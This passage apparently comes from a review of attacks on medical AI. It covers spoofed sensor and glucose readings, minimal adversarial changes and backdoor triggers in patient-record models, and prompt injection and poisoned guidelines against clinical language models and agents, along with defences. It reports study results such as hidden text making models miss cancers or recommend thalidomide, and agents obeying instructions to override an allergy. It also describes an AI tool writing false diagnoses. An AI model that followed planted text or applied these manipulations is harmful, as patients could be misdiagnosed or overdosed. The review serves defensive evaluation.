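Researchers disagree about how much skill such attacks take. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) states that attackers can use ordinary commercial equipment and need no specialised knowledge. *SoK* (2025), an overview of attacks that use signals a sensor was never meant to measure, classes electromagnetic injection as requiring detailed knowledge of the target. The attacker generally has to test which frequencies affect the target's wiring. *SoK*'s view seems more accurate for medical devices. The equipment may be cheap, but the attacker would probably need another device of the same model to practise on. McAfee's purchases suggest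 that getting one is only a modest obstacle.

Distance is a larger limitation. *SoK* reports ranges of up to 7.7 metres for attacks that use sound to vibrate parts of a sensor, and 25 metres for lasers aimed at microphones, but longer ranges tend to require equipment that is harder to carry. In the medical experiments with radio interference, the attacker had to be within about two metres. A person that close to a patient could often do harm more simply, for example by moving a sensor or changing a pump's settings. Interference would mainly appeal to someone who wanted to leave no trace on the device or in the network's logs.

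### Insulin doses with no clinician in between

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. The system is designed to require as little effort from the wearer as possible, so no clinician checks each reading. The controller will therefore almost certainly act on a false value.

The incubator formula also applies to insulin controllers. If a controller aims for a glucose level of 6 millimoles per litre and every reading is 3 too high, it will keep adding insulin until the true level approaches 3, well below the usual lower limit of 3.9. The readings would then be close to 6 and look normal. The fall would take time, because real controllers cap their doses and insulin acts far more slowly than a heater.

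Researchers cannot ethically try this on a patient. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, instead built a test rig that combines a simulated patient with a real glucose sensor. It repeats the same cycle every minute:

1. An established computer model of diabetes calculates the virtual patient's glucose level.
2. Two pumps mix a glucose solution and a salt solution to produce that concentration.
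3. A commercial sensor measures the liquid and sends the reading to a phone.
4. OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, uses the reading to calculate a dose.
5. The model works out how the dose affects the virtual patient, which gives the next glucose level.

The researchers simulated one adult eating a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, three times normally and three times under attack. In the attack runs, a custom phone app overwrote the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of the time. The controller then recommended more insulin than in the normal runs, with a spike at about 100 minutes.

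Bird and colleagues measured the sensor's error by averaging each reading's percentage difference from the true level. The error was 3.6% in the normal runs and 18.8% under attack. They treat anything below 20% as acceptable for such a sensor, so the attacked sensor would still have passed. A sensor with an acceptable average error can still be far off for an hour, which is long enough to affect a dose.

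Glucose sensors typically shut themselves off when their readings look abnormal or change too quickly, since this may indicate a fault. The attacked sensor kept running, even when the attack lapsed from time to time and the reading dropped to the true level before rising again.

Three runs with one virtual patient and one type of sensor can't show how many real systems are vulnerable. The rig also left out people's reactions. Many people with diabetes would feel shaky as their glucose fell, test their blood with a separate meter and eat something, though a child or someone asleep might not. Bird and colleagues warn that an undetected attack could be life-threatening, which is a reasonable inference from the higher doses. They have told the manufacturer about the flaw.

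Accidental faults give some idea of how false readings can harm patients. Bird and colleagues cite a recent recall of sensors that read glucose levels as lower than they were, which left people with high glucose for days without knowing it. The recall involved reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. A controller would respond to a reading lowered by an attacker in the same way as one lowered by a fault.

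An attacker could also send false commands to the pump without changing the readings. Mitra and colleagues found a recall over a security flaw in insulin pumps' remote controllers that affected more than 90,000 users. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps that an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to control wirelessly. If false commands caused an overdose, the glucose sensor would still show the patient's level falling and could warn them. A false glucose reading both causes the overdose and removes that warning.

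### What "11 of 15" means

Mitra and colleagues' count of 11 susceptible devices out of 15 came from a search of documents. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues explain the method in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, a 2024 version of the review that covers 20 devices. For each device, they identified its machine-learning technique and looked for a published attack on that technique. They then searched for known flaws in equipment that users could connect to the device. They caution that a published attack on a technique does not prove that a particular device using it is vulnerable.

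In the review of 15 devices, a device counted as "open to" false data if the researchers could cite a weakness in something connected to it. For d-Nav and another diabetes product, the weakness was in the phone's Android software. Two products that examine the retina qualified because of the same camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7. For the remaining four devices, the researchers listed only a Bluetooth or internet connection. A patient with an up-to-date phone, or a clinic with a different camera, might therefore not be exposed.

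Some of the technical details are also uncertain. Manufacturers often keep their algorithms secret, and the researchers had to guess the technique for seven of the 15 devices. The two versions of the review differ on d-Nav. The 2024 version lists a type of neural network that processes sequences and reports no known flaw in the connected sensors. The later version lists reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions, and counts the Android flaws. The 2024 version names a flaw in compatible equipment for only nine of its 20 devices. Neither 11 of 15 nor nine of 20 is a good estimate for all devices on the market, especially since the researchers chose devices with enough public information to study.

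Mitra and colleagues found that manufacturers tend to assess their own product and overlook the equipment around it. The maker of one retinal product had considered several security risks in its software, but not the camera that supplies the images. The paper also reports that for more than 65% of authorised machine-learning devices, the public summaries describe either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have done more than they published.

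Elnawawy and colleagues also tested how false glucose readings could affect a prediction model. The maker of the diabetes app they had in mind does not disclose its algorithm, so they used a published model and records from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed that an attacker could alter the sensor's readings through a known Bluetooth flaw, and simulated this by changing the recorded values. They tried to make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low, and in some tests they succeeded every time. Such a prediction could lead to an unnecessary dose of insulin.

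The false readings had to fall within the high range, up to 499 milligrams per decilitre, the highest value in the records. That limit alone would allow a jump from 70 to 180 in five minutes, which a check on the rate of change would probably catch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses its input without checking it, but weaker evidence that the attack would succeed against a product with such checks.

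Mitra and colleagues used systems-theoretic analysis to find risks that a search for known flaws would miss. This approach treats a device, its connected equipment and its users as a set of control loops. Analysts start with a harm and ask which action could cause it, then look for false information that could lead to that action. For d-Nav, the harm was dangerously low glucose and the action was an excessive insulin dose. A language model then generated a possible nine-step attack, leading from an unpatched home Wi-Fi router to a wrong dose.

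Nobody carried out those steps. The tool generates them even if the device already has a safeguard that would stop them, so manufacturers have to discard the ones that would fail. Its output is best treated as a list of things to test.

The analysis is most useful for flaws that look harmless on their own. Suppose one flaw lets an attacker change the readings from a glucose meter, and another lets them read but not change data on the patient's phone. A manufacturer that assessed the phone alone would probably rate its flaw as minor. But the phone may show when the patient last ate and how much insulin they took, and Elnawawy and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to make false glucose readings consistent with those meals and doses.

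## Finding the smallest change that flips a model's prediction

A false glucose reading has to be high enough to change the insulin dose, but not so high that it looks wrong. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. As before, x is the true record and f(x) the model's output, in this case a risk. The false record is x + d, where d is the attacker's change. If the model raises an alert whenever the risk reaches a threshold τ, an attacker who wants to silence a true alert has to solve this:

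minimise size(d)

subject to f(x + d) < τ, and x + d ∈ C

C is the set of clinically possible records, so the last condition rules out a heart rate of 900 or an adult whose height drops overnight. A change that meets both conditions is an adversarial perturbation, which alters the model's output while the record still looks ordinary. To set off a false alert, the attacker looks for a change that gives f(x + d) ≥ τ instead.

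The size of a change can mean the number of values changed, the sum of the changes or the largest single change. Someone who types false values by hand will care most about the number of values, whereas malicious software could change every value slightly. Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, also looked for the fewest devices an attacker would have to take over. They simulated a patient monitored by eight devices. Their attacks cut the models' accuracy by 32% and produced a wrong result of the attacker's choice about 20% of the time.

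### An alert with three inputs

Take an invented alert for patients who are getting worse. It uses the heart rate, the breathing rate and lactate, a blood value that often rises when the body's tissues get too little oxygen:

z = −8 + 0.04 × heart rate + 0.10 × breathing rate + 0.8 × lactate

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The alert fires when the risk reaches 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. A patient with a heart rate of 110, a breathing rate of 24 and a lactate of 3.0 millimoles per litre has z = 1.2 and a risk of 0.77, so the alert should fire. The table shows four ways to silence it.

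| What the attacker changes | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Lactate | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 110 | 24 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Lactate | 110 | 24 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Breathing rate | 110 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Heart rate | 78 | 24 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| All three | 100 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.48 |

To silence the alert by changing one input, the attacker has to lower that input by more than z divided by its weight. For lactate this is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, and for heart rate it is 30. A lactate of 1.4 is normal, so a check on permitted ranges would accept it. A heart rate of 78 is normal too, but a nurse can see 110 on the monitor. The nurse can't check lactate this way, so it is the best target for an attacker who can change only one value.

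In this model, one believable false value outweighs two true ones. If another model used ten inputs, and a believable false value for any one of them could lower z by at most 0.3, the attacker would have to falsify at least five. But lactate may have a large weight because it predicts which patients get worse, so spreading the weight more evenly across inputs could make the model less accurate.

Most machine-learned models are too complicated for this kind of division. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can calculate how strongly each input affects the output near the patient's true values. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to try many changes.

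### Why records are harder to alter than images

Most methods for finding such changes come from work on images, where every pixel can become slightly lighter or darker and the image is still valid. Adding this kind of noise to a time series of medical measurements typically produces invalid and unrealistic data, according to *Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023).

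Diagnosis codes can't change slightly, because a patient's record either contains a code or doesn't. Even swapping a code for its neighbour can produce a nonsensical record. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) note in *SurvAttack* that the codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes are adjacent in the classification but almost never occur in the same patient.

Measurements also depend on each other and on their own earlier values. A patient's blood pressure can change a lot over two days in intensive care, but their height can't. Timing is another difficulty, because a monitor records heart rate constantly while a laboratory may measure lactate only a few times a day. In one widely used set of intensive-care records, divided into hourly slots, about 57% of the values are missing. An attacker who fills in a missing value creates a record of a test that nobody ordered. The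 model may react to the presence of that record as well as to its value. For example, the mortality model in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) has a separate input for whether staff took each measurement.

Many experiments ignore some of these limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on data in tables, from medicine and other fields. Only 13 accounted for all three kinds of limit: which values can change, what form each value can take and how the values relate to each other. Written rules for these limits can also be incomplete. *CaFA* (2025) reports that under one earlier method of writing rules, altered records often satisfied every rule but were still impossible in practice. A success rate measured under weak rules is too high because it counts records that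 could not exist.

### Experiments on patient records

An early experiment used records from a Boston hospital's intensive-care units. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a neural network that predicted whether patients would die in hospital. They put a price on changes instead of a fixed limit, and minimised

(lead of the original prediction over the false one) + λ × (sum of all changes)

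A larger λ makes changes more expensive. The attack then alters fewer values, but has to alter each of them more.

Later teams changed diagnosis codes. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used insurance claims to attack models that predicted heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. Nayebi Kerdabadi's team attacked survival models that estimate how long a patient has before sudden kidney injury. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) returns to the glucose model from the team's earlier experiment and compares how easily it fails for different patients.

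| Prediction | Attacker's knowledge | Changes allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | The whole model | No fixed limit | Over half of patients flipped from "survives" to "dies" with 3% of values changed |
| Heart failure, kidney disease or dementia | Outputs only | Five codes, each swapped for a related one | 12% to 15% of patients flipped on average, and 27% at most |
| Time to kidney injury | Outputs only | Any number, if a computed similarity score stayed at 0.90 or more | Pairs of patients in the right order fell from 62–71% to 6–8% |
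| High glucose | Limited | Glucose readings only, up to the highest in the data | 44% to 100% of normal levels predicted as high, depending on the patient and on meals |

The 3% in the first row is about 27 values per record, since each record had 19 measurements over 48 hours, or 912 values. The attack moved none of the 27 by more than 15% of the measurement's range. Sun and colleagues had filled gaps in the records with averages beforehand, so some of the 27 may be those averages rather than actual laboratory results. Making a dying patient look likely to survive, which is the more dangerous error, was harder than the reverse. Creatinine and sodium were the most sensitive measurements for that kind of error, and the most recent hours generally mattered most.

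The insurance experiment had stricter limits and much less success. In one example, three swaps lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One swap replaced low back pain with a neck disorder, which a reviewer might well overlook. Access to the model's internals gave only a modest advantage. Against one of the three models, an existing white-box method flipped 11% to 12% of patients, while Ye and colleagues flipped 9% to 15% using only the model's outputs.

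The survival experiment has the most dramatic result but the least realistic attacker, who knew the patients' true order of urgency and altered the records of all 3,549 of them. Among patients who all later developed kidney injury, two of the four models got 55% of pairs right before the attack and still got 46% and 41% right afterwards. The similarity score, which a neural network computed, is also a poor substitute for a doctor's judgement. The diagnosis that the attack added most often was a heart attack, and most doctors would notice one that their patient never had.

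In the glucose experiment, people whose readings were usually normal tended to be the hardest to attack. *ROAST*, by the same group, extends the work to models that predict death and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For the mortality model, it used false pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute, although the highest rate in the data was 130. A heart can beat that fast, but a value above any in the records is not a small change.

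### Newer models and cheaper tests

The models in most of these experiments learned one task from one set of patients. A newer type, the tabular foundation model, learns from huge numbers of artificial tables. A hospital can then give it the records and outcomes of up to about 10,000 past patients, and it predicts a new patient's outcome without further training.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with white-box attacks that had to obey written rules about the data. One test predicted survival in intensive care from 186 inputs linked by 31 rules. Small changes made the predictions less accurate in that test, and also in tests on finance and web security. In the finance test, on loan applications, the two models classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the targeted cases correctly after the attack,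 compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional model. A hospital that switches to a foundation model for convenience may therefore get one that is easier to fool, although the loan figures don't show by how much.

These tests have become cheap to run. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave language-model agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, and left them to write all the code. Two of the tests searched for small changes that would mislead the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, costing 67 and 44 cents per run respectively, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18.

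Half of the models in that test predicted death in intensive care. A hospital without security specialists could now run such an audit before it starts using a model. An outsider could use the same skills for an attack, but would first need the model and the data, which Eniolade supplied in the test.

### Backdoor triggers

The attacks so far need a new calculation for each patient. A backdoor moves most of that work to the training stage. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training records and gives those records the same false outcome, so the model learns to associate the two. Later, the attacker can add the trigger to another patient's record to get the chosen prediction, while the model works normally on records without it.

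Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, tested a backdoor trigger on the records of 21,139 intensive-care patients. The trigger was a set of small changes to 17 measurements over 48 hours. It followed each measurement's natural variation, so a patient's recorded height hardly changed, and it left missing values missing.

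The trigger worked 97% of the time on average, with under 5% of the records poisoned. It worked on three types of model, from a simple formula like the alert above to a neural network, and the team did not need to know which type the victim would use. The poisoned models were about as accurate on unaltered records as models trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

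The attack has two practical weaknesses. To make the models raise false alarms, Joe and colleagues marked patients who had survived as dead. Doing this to 5% of the collection mislabels about 1,000 patients, and a hospital that compared its training data with its register of deaths would find them. The trigger also has to change every recorded value in the later patient's data, which is about 350 values, since 57% of the 816 hourly slots are empty. An insider could hardly enter them all by hand, but malicious software between the record and the model could.

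Poisoning may require far fewer records than this. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, regardless of the training set's size. If so, collecting more data doesn't protect a hospital. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports this for language models, but models trained on vital signs may differ. Joe's experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share, because the training set stayed the same size. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how backdoors also work on language models that predict death from clinical notes.

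### Training a model to resist

The main defence within the model is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make its average error L on past patients as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here y is the patient's true outcome. For each training patient, the developer searches for the change to the data that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to predict y correctly from the altered data, and repeats this many times.

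The worst case is easy to calculate for the three-input alert. Suppose an attacker can lower the heart rate by at most 5, the breathing rate by 2 and the lactate by 0.5 without anyone noticing. Together these changes lower the patient's z by 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8, from 1.2 to 0.4. The risk is then 0.60, which still triggers the alert, so no attack within those limits can silence it.

Patients closer to the threshold have no such guarantee. To protect all of them, the hospital could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31, where z is −0.8. But the alert would then also fire for every patient whose true risk is between 0.31 and 0.5. Similarly, adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unmanipulated data. *ROAST* gives this as a reason to leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs instead.

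Djilani's team tried two ways of hardening foundation models. Retraining the model's parameters helped little. Replacing the example cases given to the model with altered ones worked better, raising the share of targeted loan cases it still got right from 9.9% to 41.2%. The test was fairly demanding because the attacker could make larger changes than those used in training. But a conventional model with adversarial training reached 81.5%, so the older type looks safer where attacks are a serious concern.

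A defence can also look good because its developers tested it only against the attack they trained it on. Eniolade's hardened models were trained on one simple attack, and one of the audit's tests uses that same attack, so a good result on it is weak evidence of wider resistance. Another test is more informative because it uses a different attack that needs only the model's outputs. Eniolade also cites 2017 work in which a stronger attack defeated many proposed defences. A hospital buying a "robust" model should therefore ask which attacks the developer tried and how large the changes were. The same questions apply to disease-specific models, such as the adversarially trained Parkinson's model in *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*.

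Switching to a different type of model is a less certain remedy. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, because their attack flipped the tested transformer's predictions for under 5% of patients in both the heart failure and dementia tests. For kidney disease, however, it flipped 12.9% of the transformer's predictions, compared with 8.8% for an older type of network.

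Backdoors need other defences because the fault is already in the training data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two methods of finding poisoned images by the unusual traces they leave inside a trained model. It also reports that in November 2025, a coalition of more than 400 US healthcare organisations listed model poisoning among the threats that need dedicated plans.

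*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities* proposes running older versions of a model beside the current one and having doctors review the cases where they disagree. An older version should not react to a trigger planted in the latest round of training. The comparison would fail if the poisoned records were already in the training data when the hospital trained the oldest version it kept. The proposal is untested, and nobody has worked out what it would cost.

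### Would an attacker bother?

These experiments generally assume that the attacker can change the patient's data, and often that they can query the model many times. The survival attack, for instance, starts by measuring the effect of removing each code in turn. Patients had 66 codes on average, so this first step takes dozens of queries, which hospitals have little reason to allow an outsider to make.

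Anyone with that much access could simply make larger changes to the data. For the patient in the example, entering a normal heart rate (75), breathing rate (14) and lactate (1.0) lowers the predicted risk to 0.06, and the attacker needs no optimisation or knowledge of the model to do this. The German transplant doctors who falsely reported dialysis didn't search for the smallest change either.

Small changes are useful to an attacker when someone is checking the data. A nurse who has just seen a heart rate of 110 would probably question a recorded 75, but might accept 100 as normal variation. Software that compares each value with the previous one would also be more likely to stop the larger change. In an investigation, the attacker can more easily pass off a small discrepancy as a measurement error.

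An attacker who can't make many queries can also build a substitute model from similar data, find changes that fool it and try them on the real one. Djilani and colleagues found that tabular foundation models make good substitutes because they need little training data. Changes that fooled these models often fooled conventional models too.

The threat therefore depends on who the attacker is. A doctor typing in data has little use for a minimal change. It would be more useful to someone who has hidden software between a glucose sensor and an insulin controller, where an abrupt jump might shut the sensor off, or to a provider whose insurance claims an auditor may read.

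These tests are also useful to hospitals that aren't worried about attackers, because a model that flips after a small malicious change may also flip after a small honest error. Sun and colleagues designed their attack mainly to find the measurements that staff should take most care over. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* uses adversarial changes to imitate laboratory errors. However, such tests exaggerate the danger from honest errors because they look for the worst combination of changes. When Ye's team swapped codes at random, only about 1% of predictions flipped.

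## False text in records read by language models

A conventional alert reads a potassium result from a fixed field and compares it with a limit, and a sentence elsewhere in the record cannot change that rule. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clinician's question and the patient's notes as one continuous text. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that such models have "no formal way to tell instructions from data". Someone who adds a sentence to the notes can therefore change the information the model uses, and sometimes the task it performs.

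Many people can add such a sentence. Patients send messages, other practices send referral letters, and clinicians copy passages from older notes. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals also routinely receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected CD. Unlike the numerical attacks on prediction models, this attack requires no calculation, because ordinary sentences can be enough.

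### Facts, instructions and documents

Suppose a patient has a severe penicillin allergy, and a doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to prescribe. An attacker could plant:

- a false fact, such as a note that a later test ruled out the allergy;
- an instruction, perhaps in tiny or very pale type, to leave allergies out of the answer;
- a false document, such as a copy of the antibiotic guideline without its allergy warning.

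The altered guideline reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The guideline can affect every patient whose question retrieves it, while the false allergy note affects only one. A clinician would find the instruction strange if they noticed it, but might well believe the note.

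Some planted text falls between a fact and an instruction. An invented opinion from a team of specialists, for example, recommends an answer without commanding the model to give it.

### Hidden instructions

Clusmann's team tested hidden instructions on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. The instructions were to report that the organ looked healthy. The team placed them in the typed request, the image itself or the image shown just before it. The table shows the share of cancers that each model missed, based on 594 attacks in total.

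| Model | Without planted text | With planted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or pale text, which a person could easily overlook, misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as large, clear text. Pale text was much less effective against the two Claude models.

The team then tried two defences, telling the models to answer ethically and having a second copy of the model look for malicious content. Only the ethical prompt helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. All four models are now old, and some missed so many cancers even without an attack that no hospital should have relied on them.

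Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, planted text in patients' messages. They simulated conversations in 12 scenarios with three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The text promoted an unsuitable treatment, in some scenarios by citing invented studies. The models gave the bad advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with four of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later.

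Larger models did little better in a small follow-up test. The planted text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

These rates probably overstate how often an attack would succeed through text buried in a hospital record. The attack changed the user's own message, which a model is supposed to act on, and it required malicious code in the patient's browser. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted only red ginseng, a much easier product to recommend than thalidomide.

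### Invented details and altered guidelines

False facts can mislead a model even when the text contains no instructions. Patient Safety Learning's *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and others at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A cautionary prompt lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

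A later Mount Sinai study gave nine models false medical claims, some of them in realistic hospital notes. The models accepted the claims in 32% of the original prompts, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. One false discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models failed to flag this as unsafe. The lower rate may reflect the type of claim rather than progress, since a model may have learned that a common medical myth is false but can't have learned anything about a newly invented disease.

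The largest test of false documents is Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues' *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026). They gave 21 models 500 fictional hospital cases. For each case, the model had to choose between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful or suspicious change. The models chose the false copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

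The models did worst on some of the most dangerous changes. They chose the false copy 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning, but only 11.9% of the time when its label marked it as outdated. They identified the genuine guideline in 82.3% of decisions when it was the first of the two excerpts and in 36.7% when it was the second.

A real attack could be harder to detect because a hospital's search might return only the false version, whereas the models in this test were given both. If the false version omits a warning, nothing in the text looks suspicious, so the model could detect the omission only with information from another source. But a hospital can restrict who edits its guidelines much more easily than who writes to its patients' records.

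A successful attack doesn't always endanger a patient. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) therefore rated the answers of 13 models for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Successful attacks through a false document produced moderately harmful answers more often than successful attacks through the user's question. Reducing the number of harmful answers did not always reduce the number of severely harmful ones, so a hospital should ask about both when it compares defences.

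### Have newer models improved?

The published rates come from different tests, so comparing a 2025 figure with a 2026 one is weak evidence of progress. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tested two generations of one model on the same 100 surgical video clips. Misleading text in the request lowered accuracy from 74% to 26% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model resisted better but was still wrong on more than half of the clips when attacked.

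Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *MedMisBench*. They took medical questions that a model had answered correctly, added one false statement and asked again. At the higher of the two reasoning settings tested for each model, GPT-5.4 switched to a wrong answer in 36.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.0%. The higher setting helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly, but Gemini did slightly better at the lower one.

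Averaged over all the models, false statements succeeded 69.5% of the time when attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, and 18.5% of the time when attributed to the patient. This is a problem for hospitals, where much of the text a model reads comes from guidelines and discharge notes.

The test probably exaggerates the danger somewhat. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of them after the false statements were added, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. The models were also given no competing evidence, which a real record often contains unless the attacker has removed it. When the team added a true statement alongside the false ones, the stronger commercial models abandoned fewer than 10% of their correct answers.

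The newest commercial models in these tests date from March 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, and their rates may be lower, but the results so far give no reason to assume that a newer model is safe.

### Agents that can place orders

An agent is a language model that can operate other software, so planted text can lead it to take an action as well as give a wrong answer. The agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test built on FHIR, can read notes and laboratory results, and can create drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

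*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers attacks on medical agents running on models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions in the user's request generally worked more often than instructions in the data the agent retrieved. The agents reliably refused requests for personal information but readily accepted instructions to override an allergy. One likely reason is that doctors sometimes prescribe a drug despite a recorded allergy, so the instruction resembles a normal clinical decision.

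### False text that nobody planted

A language model can also put false text into a record without any attack. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy man in his mid-20s in London received an invitation to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his record.

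Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to medical practices, wrote a false summary about a man who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". That looks like text from a sample document, but the cause is unknown, and Anima did not answer Fortune's questions.

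A National Health Service (NHS) representative, Matthew Noble, called the incident a one-off human error. He said a staff member had noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. His account explains how the summary got past the reviewer, but not why the tool wrote it. Nobody has proved that the summary triggered the invitation, although that is the obvious explanation.

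If it did, the screening system probably worked as designed, like the MELD formula with a false dialysis entry.

If another language model reads such a record, it will find the diabetes diagnosis in a document from the patient's own practice, and the Mount Sinai results suggest that it might add details of its own. Each further summary could repeat the diagnosis, until several documents seemed to confirm one another although they all came from the same error. In the London case, the entry was labelled as generated by Annie, which helped the patient trace the mistake. Systems that copy or summarise AI-written text should keep such labels so that nobody counts the copies as independent evidence.

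### Marking untrusted text

In the simplest defence, the software puts markers around the text from the record and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Developers can also add a separate program that looks for planted text and removes it, or train the model to ignore instructions in data.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared seven existing defences with one of their own on 591 medical exam questions. They attacked MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model can discuss a case like a medical team, and ran it on two openly available models. They planted eight kinds of text, two containing instructions and six meant to persuade. The table shows how often the planted text changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

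| Defence | Qwen3.8 | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Program that removes planted text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Model trained to resist (Meta-SecAlign) | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Checking opinions against findings (the team's own) | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers did not help, probably because most of the planted text gave no instructions for the model to ignore. The best existing defences stopped the two attacks that did give instructions. But an invented consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, because it resembles an ordinary clinical note. Using the specially trained model also lowered the system's accuracy on questions without planted text from 81.4% to 61.9%.

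Discussion among the copies of the model was not a reliable protection, because they all read the same false text.

### Restricting what the model may do

Developers can also assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage. They divide the work among several agents, give each one only the data it needs, and list the tools it may use. Ordinary software blocks any other tool.

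In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) used this approach, with some further controls, to rebuild an application that writes hospital reports, then ran the same attacks on the old and new versions. The test used synthetic patients and five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Attacker's aim | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the agent use a tool it should not | 28% | 0% |
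| Replace the report with other text | 40% | 0% |
| Obtain patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through the store of reference X-rays | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis through a text field in the record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The first row comes from only 25 trials per version, but the software's logs show why the new version did better. In six of the seven trials that the redesign fixed, the model still tried to use the forbidden tool and the software blocked it. This defence therefore works even when the model has followed the planted instruction.

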